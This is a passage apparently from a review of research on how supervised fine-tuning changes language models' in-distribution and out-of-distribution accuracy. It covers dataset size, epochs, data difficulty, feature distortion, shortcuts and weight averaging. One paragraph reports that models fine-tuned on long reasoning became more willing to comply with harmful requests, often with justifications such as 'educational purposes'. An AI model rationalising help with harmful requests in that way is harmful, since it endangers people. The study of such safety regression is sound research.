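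Qi and colleagues report standard errors from four random seeds, mostly below half a percentage point, but only for scores based on 16 sampled answers. They give none for single-attempt accuracy, where the model always picks its most likely token. This suggests that the seeds changed the sampled answers and not the training. If so, the standard errors leave out the variation between training runs. Three of their models give a rough idea of that variation. These models were pretrained on 80, 160 and 320 billion tokens, then trained identically, and they scored 25.4%, 23.8% and 25.3% on the OOD questions. By majority vote over 16 answers, the 160-billion-token model went from worst to best, with 25.6% against 24.6% and 24.8%. A difference of about one percentage point between two dataset sizes is therefore weak evidence that the extra examples did harm.

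In Fesser and colleagues' protein task, out-of-distribution (OOD) scores did rise with dataset size. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted functions that are correct with the share of true functions the model finds. Increasing the fine-tuning set from 4,000 to 20,000 examples, each seen once, raised the smaller model's OOD score from 0.11 to 0.22 and its in-distribution (ID) score from 0.17 to 0.23. The larger model's OOD score rose from about 0.24 to just above 0.30. Most of the gain came from the first half of the data.

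Fesser and colleagues connected each language model to a separate protein model through additional layers, and fine-tuning had to train those layers too. These models therefore had more to learn from their first examples than a model that can already process mathematics, and the early gains may partly come from learning to process a new kind of input. The researchers trained only one model per setting on this task, so the exact shape of the plateau is uncertain.

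### When the training facts are new to the model

More examples can lower in-distribution accuracy too. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions from memory. Accuracy peaked at 240 training examples and was often lower at 1,920.

The training questions covered ten topics about places. The in-distribution (ID) test covered other facts on the same topics, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) test covered fourteen different topics. The fine-tuning examples did not contain the answers to either test, so fine-tuning could teach the model how to answer, but the model needed knowledge from pretraining to answer correctly.

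Ye and colleagues sorted the training facts by how well the base model already knew them. They turned each fact into an incomplete sentence, phrased it in 21 ways, and sampled 10 completions of each phrasing. The share of correct completions decided which of five groups the fact went into. They sorted the test facts in the same way and gave each of the five test groups equal weight in the final accuracy. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

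| Correct completions by the base model | ID, 240 examples | ID, 1,920 examples | OOD, 240 examples | OOD, 1,920 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 45.0% | 52.4% | 49.4% |
| Up to 25% | 58.0% | 52.4% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| 25–50% | 59.3% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 54.0% |
| 50–75% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| Over 75% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 50.7% | 51.7% |

Accuracy fell most, by about 10 points, after training on facts that the base model never got right. The average fall for this group over several random draws of training examples was 8.9 points. Ye and colleagues also report a fall of up to 14%, but that figure compares 1,920 unknown facts with 240 partly known ones, so it mixes the effect of dataset size with the effect of how well the model knew the facts. On the OOD test, accuracy fell by no more than 3 points for any group and rose slightly for two. The study is therefore better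 evidence of lost accuracy within the trained topics than outside them.

Training on unknown facts most harmed the facts that the model knew only weakly. After training on 1,920 unknown facts, the model correctly answered 16% of the test questions from the "up to 25%" group. After training on 1,920 facts from that same group, it correctly answered 40%. On the best-known test facts, the scores were closer, at 83% and 93%. One plausible reason is that a model trained to give answers it has no basis for learns to guess, and the guesses displace weak knowledge.

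Ye and colleagues ranked the model's weights by how much fine-tuning had changed them, to see where the damage was. Just 1% of the weights accounted for about 70% of the total change, and 20% accounted for about 92%. They then reset the most-changed weights to their values in the base model, without further training. For the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts, resetting 20% of the weights raised in-distribution accuracy from 45.0% to 54.8%, and resetting 40% raised it to 55.4%. Accuracy improved even on the questions used for training.

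They conclude that up to 90% of the weight updates did not improve the model's knowledge. The experiment shows that the largest changes were unnecessary, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Resetting 60% of the weights instead of 40% undid only another 2 or 3% of the total change, yet accuracy fell below 2% in every group, so some of the smallest changes were evidently essential for answering at all.

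Resetting also raised the accuracy of the model trained on 240 unknown facts, from 55.3% to 59.8%. The accuracy gap between the two dataset sizes shrank from about 10 points to about 4.

### Repeating the same examples

OOD accuracy falls most regularly when fine-tuning repeats the same data. In the other series by Qi and colleagues, which used 100,000 mathematics problems, ID accuracy rose until about the eighth epoch and then levelled off. OOD accuracy peaked after two to four epochs (about 1,560 to 3,125 steps) and then declined.

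Fesser and colleagues found the same order of events in all three biological tasks. On the genetic-variant task, the smaller model's ID accuracy rose from about 0.68 after one epoch to 0.90 after sixteen. Its OOD accuracy peaked at about 0.73 and had fallen to about 0.68 after 32 epochs. On the drug-target task, OOD accuracy fell roughly 18 points from its peak.

The 5-point fall on the genetic-variant task is not large compared with the likely noise. The dataset has only 1,449 examples, so the OOD test can contain a few hundred at most. With 300 questions and an accuracy of 0.7, the standard error is about 2.6 points. Fesser and colleagues averaged three training runs, which reduces the noise from training but not from the choice of questions. The 18-point fall is much too large to be explained by noise of this size, but the OOD test for that task covers a single disease, and another might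 have given a different result.

The more persuasive evidence is that OOD accuracy peaked before ID accuracy on several tasks and in two model families, Qwen3 and Gemma 4. But the studies by Qi et al. and Fesser et al. share two authors and much of their design, so they are not fully independent.

### Repeats in place of new examples

If repetition were harmful in itself, new examples should win when the number of steps is the same. Kopiczko and colleagues found the opposite for long worked solutions, in which a model reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers. They kept training at 51,200 steps, with one example per step, and measured average accuracy on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

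| Distinct examples | Epochs | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high after 32 passes over 1,600 examples as after one pass over 51,200. But unfinished answers count as wrong, and the single-pass model finished only 24% of its answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, compared with about 89% for the 32-pass model. The single-pass model scored 11.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Much of the benefit of repetition may therefore be that the model learned to stop reasoning and give an answer.

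A rough calculation supports this. If the single-pass model finished 24% of its answers and 17% of all its answers were correct, then about 70% of the finished ones were correct, compared with about 44% for the model trained for 32 epochs. The gap between 17% and 39% therefore overstates the difference in reasoning ability. The single-pass model didn't necessarily reason better, though, because it probably finished mainly the easier questions.

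Repetition also stops helping at some point, which depends on the model. Qwen3-4B did best with 8 epochs and then lost more than half its accuracy by 128, while Olmo3-7B hardly changed after 16. Kopiczko and colleagues found that the gains stopped at about the point where the model had memorised its training answers, so that its top prediction matched nearly every token. Qwen3-4B matched 96% of these tokens by the eighth epoch. They suggest using this measure to decide when to stop training, since it needs no test questions. However, waiting for 100% would have meant training Qwen3-4B for too long.

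These tests are close to the training data, which included mathematics, so they reveal little about OOD accuracy. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, made a similar comparison with tests further from the training task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter base model, on long solutions to mathematics problems and tested it on programming, science, general knowledge and instruction following. All three training runs took 640 steps:

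| Benchmark | Base model | 20,480 examples once, batch size 32 | 2,560 examples 8 times, batch size 32 | 20,480 examples 8 times, batch size 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, ID) | 14.7% | 48.0% | 61.7% | 66.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 44.1% | 46.8% | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8% | 70.5% | 73.6% | 74.4% |
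| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 59.8% | 63.4% | 68.9% |

With a batch size of 32, eight passes over the small set beat one pass over the large set on every benchmark in the table except a test of recognising false statements, where the single pass scored 75.2% and the repeated set 72.6%. The single pass left the model more than 4 points worse than the base model at following instructions. The large dataset alone does not explain this drop, because the same 20,480 examples gave the best instruction-following score when the model trained on them eight times in larger batches.

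### A fall followed by a recovery

The single-epoch result fits a pattern that Ren and colleagues found when they tested checkpoints throughout their eight-epoch runs. On several OOD benchmarks, accuracy fell early in training, recovered, and ended above the base model's. Mathematics scores sometimes dipped too, but less and for a shorter time. The pattern held when they used solutions from a different teacher model and when they trained on programming problems instead of mathematics. Scores were fairly stable across three random seeds.

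The model's answers grew sharply longer at first, were longest at about the time when accuracy was lowest, and then became shorter. In the early answers, the model tended to repeat the same unproductive approaches. Later it checked its work more and wandered less. Ren and colleagues think the model copied the length of the training solutions before it learned the reasoning in them.

Accuracy can show the same dip as the dataset grows. According to Ren and colleagues, *Through the Valley* (Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on small sets of long solutions made models wordier and worse at mathematics, and that larger sets reversed the drop in accuracy, especially for larger models. Researchers who stopped at a few thousand examples could therefore conclude that fine-tuning does harm, even if a larger set would have helped.

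To find when continued training starts to do damage, Ren and colleagues also trained on the same 20,480 examples for 16 epochs under three learning-rate schedules. When the learning rate started at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and fell gradually to near zero, scores on most benchmarks held steady or kept improving. When it stayed at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, some OOD scores fell late in training. When it stayed at $10^{-4}$, OOD scores fell broadly, mathematics scores also fell, and answers grew longer again. All three runs used the same data and number of steps, so the number of epochs alone did not determine whether OOD accuracy fell.

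One ability, refusing harmful requests, got worse even in the ordinary eight-epoch runs. All three models that Ren and colleagues tested became much more likely to comply with such requests after training on long mathematics solutions. Training on the same solutions without the long reasoning had a much smaller effect. The fine-tuned models' responses often included a justification for helping, such as that the request was for educational purposes. A phrase-matching test found such justifications in 6% of the base model's responses and 67% of those from the model trained on long reasoning. An average over reasoning benchmarks would not have shown this loss.

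### Why the results differ

Answer length explains part of the disagreement. In the factual study by Ye and colleagues, the model only had to name the answer in at most 16 tokens. It could learn to do that from a few hundred examples, and further training could only change the facts it had already stored. A model trained on solutions of several thousand tokens has to learn how to structure the reasoning and when to stop. Its scores can keep rising for many epochs because it is still learning to produce a usable answer.

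The content of the answers matters as well as their length. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on two kinds of short solution to the same 20,000 mathematics problems. Solutions by a strong model, with the long reasoning removed, raised the programming score from 37.5% to 40.3%. Human-written solutions of mixed quality, many with missing steps, lowered it from 37.5% to 20.4%. They also lowered instruction following from 64.2% to 52.8% and did not help with mathematics. Neither the number of examples nor the subject can explain the difference, since both were the same in the two datasets.

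Data quality also affects whether a larger set is worth having. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions written by either an 8-billion-parameter or a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They varied dataset size and epochs, which makes it possible to compare sets of different sizes at the same number of epochs:

| Epochs | Distinct examples | Accuracy with the 8B teacher | Accuracy with the 0.6B teacher |
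|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 → 25,600 | 10.6% → 13.3% | 2.2% → 3.8% |
| 4 | 1,600 → 6,400 | 22.1% → 24.1% | 6.9% → 6.5% |
| 16 | 400 → 1,600 | 26.1% → 35.5% | 20.6% → 20.8% |
| 32 | 200 → 800 | 24.5% → 30.1% | 21.6% → 20.2% |

Quadrupling the data always helped when it came from the stronger teacher, but made almost no difference, and sometimes did slight harm, when it came from the weaker one. Data can be high-quality in this sense without being correct. In another experiment, solutions with wrong final answers trained the model about as well as correct ones, perhaps because the wrong ones came from harder problems.

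In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by the length of their reference solutions, since models fail more often on problems with longer ones. At any fixed difficulty, accuracy rose with dataset size and then levelled off, at a smaller size for easy problems than for hard ones. The best difficulty for the training examples increased with the size of the set. Removing the hardest tenth of the examples helped when the set was small and hurt when it was large.

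Liu and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss on the test into parts:

$$R_{\text{test}} = \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + (R_{\text{train}} - \hat{R}_{\text{train}}) + (R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{train}})$$

Here $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the training examples, $R_{\text{train}}$ is the expected loss on new examples from the same source, and $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on the test distribution. The first bracket is the ordinary generalization gap. The second is the extrapolation gap, which comes from the difference between the training source and the test distribution. If the test is hard, training on easy problems leaves a small generalization gap but a large extrapolation gap, whereas training on a small set of very hard problems does the reverse.

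One test of this used artificial arithmetic problems, whose difficulty was set by the number of operations. Training on easy problems raised scores on easy tests but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on harder problems. Training on too few very hard problems lowered scores at every difficulty, even though the model had fitted its training examples. More data made this drop smaller. Each difficulty level had only 50 test questions, so individual scores are noisy, but the overall pattern is clear.

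The unknown facts in the factual study are an extreme case of hard data. Arithmetic problems share rules, so a model trained on enough of them can solve new ones. But knowing where one person was born doesn't help a model predict where another was born, so training on more unknown facts cannot close the generalization gap.

Model size also matters. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same long solutions, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every benchmark. Small models also kept writing overlong answers. The regular declines reported by Qi and colleagues and by Fesser and colleagues were in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B was the model most harmed by repetition in the table above. Large models can also do worse with more data, as the largest models in the factual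 study did, at 70 billion parameters.

The remaining difference is how much training each model received. The number of steps is a poor basis for comparison because the learning rates differ. With the optimizer that Qi, Ye and Ren and their colleagues all used, the size of each step is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so adding up the learning rates over a run gives a rough idea of how far training could have moved the weights. Most of these runs lowered the rate gradually to near zero, which makes the sum about half the peak rate times the number of steps:

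| Run | Steps | Peak learning rate | Sum of learning rates | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, 240 examples | 30 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.00015 | at or near its peak |
| Factual questions, 1,920 examples | 240 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0012 | up to 3 points lower |
| Mathematics, 1B model, 4 epochs | 3,125 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.016 | at or near its peak |
| Long solutions, 14B model, 8 epochs | 640 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.016 | above the base model |
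| Long solutions, 16 epochs, falling rate | 1,280 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.032 | steady or rising |
| Long solutions, 16 epochs, constant rate | 1,280 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.06 | late fall on some tests |
| Long solutions, 16 epochs, constant doubled rate | 1,280 | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.12 | broad fall |
| Mathematics, 1B model, 32 epochs | 25,000 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.13 | below its peak |

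By this measure, the recovery that Ren and colleagues found and the early peak that Qi and colleagues found came from runs of similar strength. The two results may describe different parts of a similar curve, in which OOD accuracy rises for a while and then falls under much heavier training. This agreement is only suggestive, because the models, batch sizes and data differ so much. The results on factual questions do not fit this curve, because accuracy fell there after less than a tenth as much training. The content of the examples explains that drop better than the length of the run does.

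### How far these experiments isolate dataset size

Changing the number of examples means also changing the number of epochs, the batch size or the number of steps. Qi, Fesser and Ye and their colleagues kept the epochs fixed when they varied dataset size, so larger sets also meant longer training. The factual study has no run with 240 examples repeated eight times. That run would take the same 240 steps as one pass over 1,920 examples, so comparing the two would help show whether the extra facts or the longer training did the harm.

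Qi and colleagues have one pair of runs matched in length, since a single pass over 400,000 examples takes as many steps as four passes over 100,000. The repeated run was at or near the highest OOD accuracy in its series, so repetition had not yet visibly lowered accuracy at that length. Accuracy clearly declined only in the longer repeated runs, and no run on new examples was as long. The common advice to prefer new data over more epochs may be right for small models, but neither Qi and colleagues nor Fesser and colleagues tested it at the lengths where repetition lowered accuracy.

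Ren and colleagues came closest to changing dataset size alone. Two of their runs had the same number of steps and epochs, but one used eight times as many distinct examples, in batches eight times as large. The larger set gave better results on every benchmark in their table above, including a gain of 5.5 points in instruction following. Larger batches also make each gradient less noisy, and the model processed eight times as many tokens, so the variety of the examples may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger datasets generally lower OOD accuracy.

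The best opposing evidence comes from Kopiczko and colleagues, who used MMLU to test how much general knowledge models retained after fine-tuning. They compared repeated training on 200 examples with a single pass over larger and larger sets, matched for the number of steps. Both kinds of training lowered the score, but the larger sets lowered it more. This may be because a model's training loss is close to zero once it has memorised 200 solutions, so further steps may barely change what it does.

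## The view that fine-tuning overwrites general features

A neural network computes many intermediate quantities, called features, from an input before it gives an answer. In a language model, for example, a feature might represent which person in a sentence did something to the other. One common explanation for lost out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is that pretraining produces features that work for a wide range of inputs, and fine-tuning then changes them to suit a narrow range.

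There are several reasons to believe this explanation. Nothing in the fine-tuning loss preserves other abilities, so a gradient step can damage a feature that only OOD inputs need. In-distribution (ID) accuracy can keep rising because it depends on the features that training improves. Longer training tends to move the weights further from the base model, which fits the late declines that Qi and colleagues and Fesser and colleagues found. Ye and colleagues raised accuracy on factual questions just by resetting some of the changed weights to their original values.

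### A new output layer on pretrained features

The best-known formal argument for this view comes from image classification. In the early 2020s, developers usually adapted an image model to new labels by replacing its last layer with a new, randomly initialized one. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares full fine-tuning, which updates every layer, with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained layers and trains only the new last layer.

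They analysed the difference in a model with two linear layers:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

The input $x$ is a list of numbers, the matrix $B$ turns it into a smaller number of features, and the output layer $v$ gives each feature a weight. With squared error as the loss, a gradient step on a training example $(x, y)$ changes the features of any other input $u$ by

$$\Delta B\,u = -2\eta\,(v^\top B x - y)\,(x^\top u)\,v$$

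where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $v^\top B x - y$ is the model's error on the training example. It is usually large at first, because a random output layer gives nearly arbitrary answers, so the first steps can change the pretrained features a lot. The factor $x^\top u$ is zero when $u$ is perpendicular to $x$. An input that is perpendicular to every training example therefore keeps its old features. But the output layer has meanwhile adapted to the changed features of the training examples, and it misreads the unchanged ones.

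A small example shows the effect. Suppose the right answer is always $x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has already found this sum as its single feature. In all the training examples $x_2$ is 0, and the output weight $v$ starts at 0. Linear probing raises $v$ to 1, and the model is then right on every input. Full fine-tuning raises $v$ and also the coefficient $b$ of $x_1$ inside the feature, and it stops when $vb = 1$. With very small steps, $v^2 - b^2$ stays at its starting value of −1 throughout, so training ends with $v \approx 0.79$ and $b \approx 1.27$:

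$$f(x) = 0.79\,(1.27\,x_1 + x_2) \approx x_1 + 0.79\,x_2$$

This model fits the training data perfectly, but it outputs 0.79 instead of 1 when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. Stopping earlier would not help, because $v$ rises towards 0.79 and never reaches 1. A bad starting value can cause a much larger error. If $v$ starts at 3, both $v$ and the output end at about 2.85. If $v$ starts at 1, the model makes no errors on the training data, so training changes nothing.

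Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result. At every moment of fine-tuning, the OOD loss satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{OOD}}} \ge \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

The most important quantities are $\varphi$, the distance between the initial output layer and the ideal one, and $\epsilon$, the error in the pretrained features. The cosine measures how much the features depend on directions that are missing from the training data, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The number of features is $k$, and $w_\star$ is the true function. The bound guarantees some OOD loss when the features are good but the output layer starts far from the ideal one. If the features are poor,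 $\epsilon$ is large and the right-hand side is negative, so the bound allows any OOD loss.

The proof suggests a remedy, which is to train the output layer alone first and then fine-tune the whole model. Kumar and colleagues tested all three methods on image datasets with ten shifted test sets, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches:

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
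|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap between full fine-tuning and linear probing shrinks from 7 points to 5 without the sketch dataset, where full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and linear probing 79.7%. Even when the researchers picked the checkpoint and learning rate with the best OOD accuracy, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing, so overfitting late in training does not explain the gap.

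Full fine-tuning outperformed linear probing in two cases where the theory allows for it. On a new test set collected in almost the same way as the training data, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. On a shifted test of animal photographs, with pretrained features from a weaker model, the scores were 71% and 66%.

Direct measurements of the features fit the theory less well. On the animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of OOD images almost as far as those of ID images (0.0167 versus 0.0188), but the theory attributes the harm to the difference between these distances. Training the output layer first made both movements more than fifteen times smaller. The experiment links OOD accuracy to how much the features change overall, but gives only weak evidence that uneven change causes the harm.

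The ranking of the methods has not held everywhere either. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven ways of fine-tuning image models on six kinds of image. Full fine-tuning had the highest OOD accuracy, at 73%, and linear probing had the lowest, at 61%.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A model can also lose OOD accuracy because it learns a rule that works in the training data and fails elsewhere. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, and have studied it most closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In the usual training sets, the first sentence nearly always implies the second if it contains all of the second's words. A model can therefore score well by checking for shared words, but it will then wrongly conclude that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".

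McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to detect this. It has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the first sentence implies the second in only half the pairs. Four models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, did well on MNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs without implication, they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest model, scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and the object.

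Models learn the shortcut because most of the relevant training examples support it. Among the MNLI pairs whose first sentence contains every word of the second, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support it and 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the shortcut, because 133 have a negation only in the first sentence. A model can classify those correctly with another shortcut, such as predicting contradiction when only the first sentence contains "not".

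More data from the same source doesn't correct the shortcut, because the proportions stay the same. Doubling MNLI would give about 4,300 supporting pairs and 520 contradicting ones. A model that used only word overlap would still do best by giving implication a probability of 89%, and the larger sample would support that estimate more strongly. Learning more than the shortcut would also barely lower the loss. The 2,419 supporting and contradicting pairs now in MNLI are only 0.6% of its roughly 393,000 training pairs. Moving from the 89% estimate to perfect predictions on all 2,419 would lower the average training loss by only about 0.002.

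A very small training set, on the other hand, may be too small to teach the shortcut at all. In that case the model still relies mostly on what it learned in pretraining, and its OOD accuracy can fall as the set grows. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a language model of 2019, on between 16 and 512 examples per label. They used two inference datasets and a set of paired questions from the website Quora, where the task is to spot duplicates. For each they had a shifted test full of pairs that share their words but not their meaning:

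| Training data | Shifted test | ID score before | ID score after 512 per label | OOD score before | OOD score after 512 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | HANS | 51.1 | 84.3 | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| Quora questions | PAWS | 35.4 | 82.1 | 51.8 | 29.6 |
| SNLI | Scramble Test | 49.7 | 88.1 | 64.7 | 50.1 |

The HANS average understates the change because a model that always answers "yes" gets half the pairs right. On the word-overlap part of HANS, accuracy rose to 100% on pairs where "yes" was correct and fell below 10% on the others, declining gradually as the training set grew.

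Larger training sets also meant more training steps, so Utama and colleagues fixed the number of examples and varied the number of epochs. Accuracy on the "no" pairs of HANS dropped at once and then stayed roughly level, and they concluded that the number of examples matters more than the number of steps. The conclusion is plausible, but accuracy had already dropped in the shortest runs, and a single epoch takes 192 steps with 512 examples per label and a batch size of 8. The experiment shows that further repetition lowered accuracy little more, but it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the first hundred or so steps.

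Shortcut learning differs from the process in the two-layer model because the features that represent word order may survive intact while the model stops using them. If the problem is a shortcut, developers should instead add training examples that contradict it. McCoy and colleagues found that training on HANS-like pairs made the failures less severe.

### When the decline begins

Both processes should lower OOD performance as fine-tuning goes on. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tracked pretrained image models from epoch to epoch in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. They measured effective robustness, the difference between a model's OOD accuracy and the OOD accuracy predicted from its ID accuracy. It rose early in fine-tuning and then declined, and on a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set it vanished by the end. Models that started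 from random weights had little effective robustness at any point in training.

At its peak, one of the pretrained models correctly classified 10% of the images that every standard model in the comparison got wrong. By the end of training, its pattern of errors looked like the standard models'. One would expect this if fine-tuning gradually replaced general features with the ones that any model learns from ImageNet.

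But the models' OOD accuracy kept rising while their effective robustness fell. One comparison also fits the overwriting view badly. Andreassen and colleagues found that CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, had high effective robustness without any training on ImageNet. It had none when they trained a new output layer on ImageNet and kept all the other layers frozen. CLIP's features could not have changed, so a model can lose effective robustness through its output layer alone.

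More recent experiments on language models found that OOD accuracy itself fell. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models on a card game in which the player must use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. Llama-3.2-11B had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, and its OOD accuracy kept improving until about checkpoint 140. OOD accuracy then declined, while the loss on held-out ID games kept falling and ID accuracy kept rising.

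Jin and colleagues describe the decline as forgetting, but it also looks like shortcut learning. If a jack is worth 10 in every training game, a model can learn that value as a fixed fact without raising its training loss. It may still be able to add 11 to another number.

They then applied reinforcement learning (RL) from many different checkpoints. In RL, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones, here the correct ones, more likely. RL recovered part of the lost OOD accuracy but generally did not exceed the earlier peak from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It worked only when started from checkpoints 420 to 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the ID games. RL works by comparing good and bad answers, and a model that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds produces too few of one kind.

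The same pattern appeared when they trained Qwen-2.5 models on long reasoning examples and then applied RL on mathematics. The OOD average covers six benchmarks, including science questions, following instructions and safety:

| Model | OOD average at the best SFT checkpoint | At the end of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

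The average hides large differences between benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the instruction-following score fell from 61.4 to 52.1 during SFT, and RL left it at 52.3. On SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, RL raised the score to 32.1, above the 27.7 of the best SFT checkpoint. These results are hard to describe as simple recovery, because RL on mathematics restored little of one ability and improved another beyond its earlier level. The SuperGPQA comparison also slightly favors SFT, because the SFT peak is the best of many noisy scores.

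*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) had reported similar results from the card game a little earlier. The two papers share a lead author, so they are not independent. In the earlier paper, Llama's OOD accuracy fell from 17.5% to 9.0% during SFT and returned to 15.4% after RL. Qwen's fell from 19.7% to 17.1% and returned to 19.7%. All these scores are multiples of 1/234, which suggests a test of 234 games. Llama's drop would then be 20 games, which is unlikely to be chance, but Qwen's would be only 6, which could be.

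### Moving the weights back

If fine-tuning does harm by moving the weights away from useful values, moving them back should undo some of it. Utama and colleagues tried to prevent the movement by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{FT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $\theta_i^*$ is the original value of weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor $\alpha$ grows during training, so the penalty matters most at the start. With 512 examples per label, the penalty raised the HANS score from 54.8 to 60.2, recovering about 70% of the drop. On the other two shifted tests, it recovered about a third. In-distribution scores fell by less than 2 points. Freezing the lower layers was less reliable, since freezing the first 18 improved the model's score on HANS but lowered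 it on the Scramble Test.

Another method needs no change to training. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned an image model as usual and then averaged each weight with its original value:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

In this formula, $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $\theta_1$ is the fine-tuned weights, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Accuracy stayed high along the whole line between the two networks, although there was no guarantee that their average would work at all. According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), standard fine-tuning gave 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 68.6% on five shifted versions. Averaging the weights raised these to 87.1% and 77.4%. The gain of almost 9 points on the shifted versions, without further training, is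 strong evidence that distance from the original weights was hurting OOD accuracy. It also suggests that "overwriting" is too strong a word for these models, since undoing half the change was enough to restore the accuracy.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, averaged an early and a late SFT checkpoint to combine the variety of the early model's answers with the accuracy of the late one. They tested on mathematics, so their results are little evidence about other abilities. *Forget About It* (2025) is more relevant. Its method repeatedly mixes the weights with those of an earlier checkpoint while the model trains on a series of tasks. With Qwen3-14B, this gave higher final accuracy across the tasks than more complicated methods, though in some other settings it did no better than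 training on old data again.

Jin and colleagues identified which part of the weight change mattered in the card game. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. Fine-tuning rotated these directions but hardly changed the amounts. When they restored the original directions for the 20% of components that stretch the input most, or in the first quarter of the layers, the models regained 70% to 80% of their out-of-distribution performance. This is some of the best evidence for the overwriting view in language models, although it comes from a single narrow task.

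*Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning leaves the features alone and only makes some tokens more or less likely everywhere. Yang took 14 pairs of base and further-trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, gave every token a fixed bonus or penalty, and adjusted the overall confidence of the predictions. This removed at most 36% of the increase in loss on web text, and almost none for models further trained on mathematics. The 36% may overstate the role of simple shifts, since the same correction removed 29% of the loss from a model with purely random damage. Most of the change therefore depends on the context, as one would expect if the features had changed.

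### Replaying pretraining data

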